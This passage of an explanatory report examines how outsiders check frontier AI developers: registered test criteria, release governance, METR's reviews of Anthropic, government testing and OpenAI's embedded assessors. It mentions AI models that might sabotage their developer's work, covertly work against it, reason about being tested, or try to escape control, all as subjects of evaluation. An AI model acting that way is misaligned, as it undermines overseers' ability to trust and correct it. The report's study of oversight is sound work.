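| Later changes | The developer publishes its reasons, and the verdict under both versions |

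OpenAI says it already sets its indicative scores before testing. A register would add a public record of when they were set and a rule for combining tests that disagree. It would also settle scoring details such as whether refusals count as successes, a choice that decided the result of GPT-6 Astra's tacit-knowledge test.

Outsiders could also find mistakes before the test began. Suppose the model in the table is harmless, and a quarter of novices succeed with or without it. With 30 people in each group, chance variation is so large that the model would pass only about one time in seven. Even with 150 in each group, it would pass only about half the time. A reviewer of Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4 could have warned that the trial's upper cut-off might be impossible to reach.

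The developer would need to register before testing any version of the model, including early versions tested during training. Publishing some details would help attackers, so the developer could give the full entry to a government institute and publish only a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the text.

Registering a criterion doesn't ensure that it is a good one. A developer that knows its last model scored 60% can register a cut-off of 90%. A test may also stop being useful or turn out to contain an error, so developers must be able to change an entry. A register can only show what changed and when.

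### Who can overrule whom

Someone must still decide whether to release a model, and companies try to protect that decision by separating the people who assess the model from those who want to sell it.

At OpenAI the separation is incomplete, because the chief executive can overrule the Safety Advisory Group and only the board can overrule him. The Safety and Security Committee, which can review his decisions, belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's governance, only two of the Foundation's 11 directors don't also sit on the company's board. One of the two is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. The nine who sit on both boards owe duties to investors as well as to the charitable mission.

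That overlap doesn't show that the directors would approve a dangerous release. The short time for review may limit their oversight more than the overlap does. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, and it released the model on 3 September, so directors who had not followed the work beforehand would have had two days to object.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision on Opus 4 themselves. Today, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve a release if Anthropic justifies it largely by the danger from rivals' models. Management can decide on any other release alone. The Trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, but Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it didn't do so for the August 2026 report, and thinks it should next time.

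Staff can raise concerns when the formal bodies don't. OpenAI's framework allows any employee to report a suspected violation. Anthropic's 2025 policy promised an anonymous channel to the Responsible Scaling Officer, with a route to the board for complaints about the officer. California's SB 53 adds legal protection for whistleblowers. Staff can use these channels to report violations that outsiders would never notice, but only if they see enough to recognise them. In July, Anthropic stopped giving its full Risk Reports to all ordinary staff, so fewer employees can now do so.

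### METR's reviews of Anthropic

An outside reviewer can check the evidence behind a verdict. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025, starting with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Anthropic shared both the full and redacted drafts for that review, so METR could see what the public version would leave out.

Anthropic has revised reports after METR read them. In March, METR (2026) reviewed both the February version and the March revision of the report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work. It also reviewed two versions of the report on automated research, which relied mainly on the staff survey. METR (2026) recommended that readers use its original review, which covered the report as first received. This is good practice because a developer could otherwise submit weak reasoning, fix it with the reviewer's help and receive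 a review with no criticisms.

The terms of access have varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Even an unused veto weakens a favourable review somewhat, since readers can't tell whether the company has blocked an unfavourable one elsewhere. Readers of medical journals have a similar problem when failed trials go unpublished.

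Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for METR. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR had been working at Anthropic since August. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

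METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate from the main benchmark was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

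The work also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures. The public statement wasn't false, but it omitted the doubt most relevant to a threshold set at two, and readers couldn't have discovered this without an outsider who had read both versions.

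METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Cotra (2026) works at METR but had no part in the project. After reading its public report alongside Anthropic's policy, she wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that she thought the threshold had been crossed. Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is compatible with either view, so the verdict depends on whether Anthropic must show that it is below the threshold or someone else must show that it is above.

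METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't easily judge METR's conclusions for themselves. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers, which is a credible reason in a report about how to do AI research faster. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions freely, along with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

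Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks METR is not independent enough to be a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. A bank can't send away the supervisors whom regulators place inside it, although Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to these supervisors.

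METR has called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, reported a miscounted survey answer and contradicted the company on a threshold. A captured reviewer would be unlikely to do this, so the record is some evidence that METR is not captured. It can't settle the concern about access, because the harshest review would also be the most likely to make a company reconsider the arrangement.

### Government tests and their limits

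Government institutes have no commercial interest in a launch and can use classified knowledge, which matters most for nuclear weapons. But they have mostly tested models by agreement with the developer. Callahan, a writer for Forkast, reports that on 26 June 2026 the US government cleared GPT-5.6 for release under a voluntary framework. OpenAI launched it on 9 July. Callahan doubts that such tests predict ordinary behaviour, because the model reasons about the test itself.

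In an account of its external testing, OpenAI writes that independent evaluations "supplement" the ones it runs under its Preparedness Framework. A worrying outside result can change what the company ships, as SecureBio's did before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, but OpenAI decides what the result means for the threshold.

Tests of a finished model also come too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final version couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development. A company's monitoring and its response to warnings also affect the risk, and an outsider who receives only the model can't examine either.

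### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, the company announced four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | It can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
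| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

The access is new but narrower than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. For six weeks from early December, its staff can use a handful of models, read the models' unedited reasoning and examine records of earlier tests. They can request more access and will publish which requests OpenAI refused. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety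 research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

OpenAI had a large part in choosing the questions. In September it published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle is that assessors give the company time to fix problems before publication. METR can set its own priorities within the training run, but none of the four areas covers whether OpenAI placed a model at the right capability level or was right to release it. Although the focus on training and internal use is reasonable after the July incident, it leaves out the decisions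 for which OpenAI has published the fewest criteria.

OpenAI can ask assessors to remove confidential information from their reports. Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), prohibit OpenAI from doing so simply because a finding is unfavourable, and they allow Apollo to explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the agreement. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings. The committee's directors may therefore learn things that management would have left out, although disputes are still settled within OpenAI.

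Transluce accepts no payment beyond computing and workspace, but OpenAI must approve the staff it sends. Goodfire's position is more awkward because, according to a report Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work, though he welcomes the extra help and considers all four groups good choices. Transluce's six-week assignment runs into January and Apollo's four-month assignment runs until at least March, so it is too early to say whether the programme will change any of OpenAI's decisions.

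### Grading the documents

Outsiders without any access can still grade companies' published frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the research group SaferAI, scores twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it governs the whole process. The study gives a quotation, a reason and a suggested improvement for each of its 780 scores, so companies can dispute individual scores.

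The scores range from 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice in the group on every criterion would reach 54%. This suggests that better frameworks are possible, although low scores may be natural in such a young field, according to the study.

Most of the twelve companies in the study score near zero on looking for unknown risks, and OpenAI stopped promising to look for them in 2025. All twelve score below 25% on stating how much risk they will accept. The median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk is zero, and seven companies score zero on internal audit. Several frameworks, including Anthropic's, have changed since the study, so the grades may not fit the current versions.

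SaferAI lists as limitations that documented commitments may not reflect practice, and that it scores whether a commitment is present rather than how good it is. OpenAI promised independent audits in its 2023 framework that reportedly never happened, and a grader who read only the document would have given credit for them. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview although no threshold required it to, and the same grader would have missed that decision. A company may also lose marks for deleting a promise it isn't keeping, even though doing so makes it more honest.

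### Who should set the criteria

In most of these arrangements, the developer sets the threshold, so even a perfect assessor with full access would be checking the developer against its own rule. METR, for example, can find it plausible that Anthropic has crossed an early-warning threshold, but Anthropic set that threshold.

Some proposals would take part of that choice away from developers. The ban on unreasonably risky models that New York dropped from its RAISE Act would have applied even to models that a developer's own framework allowed. Anthropic now recommends that outside bodies judge whether a developer's safety argument is good enough at the highest capability levels. The Frontier Model Forum thinks that people besides developers should help decide how much risk is acceptable. Under the benchmark behind SaferAI's grades, companies would state that amount as a probability and a severity.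 A government could then set the figure itself, as aviation regulators do.

Turning such a figure into a test would be difficult. Suppose a regulator allowed each developer a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of enabling a mass-casualty attack. If 100 people a year tried to use the developer's model for one, the model could add no more than about one in a million to each person's chance of success. To confirm that directly, testers would need about three million attempts with no successes. In practice, somebody would have to use a threat model to convert the regulator's number into a score on a much easier test. If the developer wrote the threat model, it would regain much of the discretion it had lost.

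A regulator could also write the threat model, or approve it before testing, but would need good enough evidence to defend it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of auditing is premature. She says companies make few claims that anyone can cleanly verify, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape control. She argues that standards can't develop if outsiders have to rely on opaque judgment. A regulator setting a threshold for automated AI research today could start from METR's estimate of a doubling, but without its own access it couldn't see most of the evidence METR found most informative.
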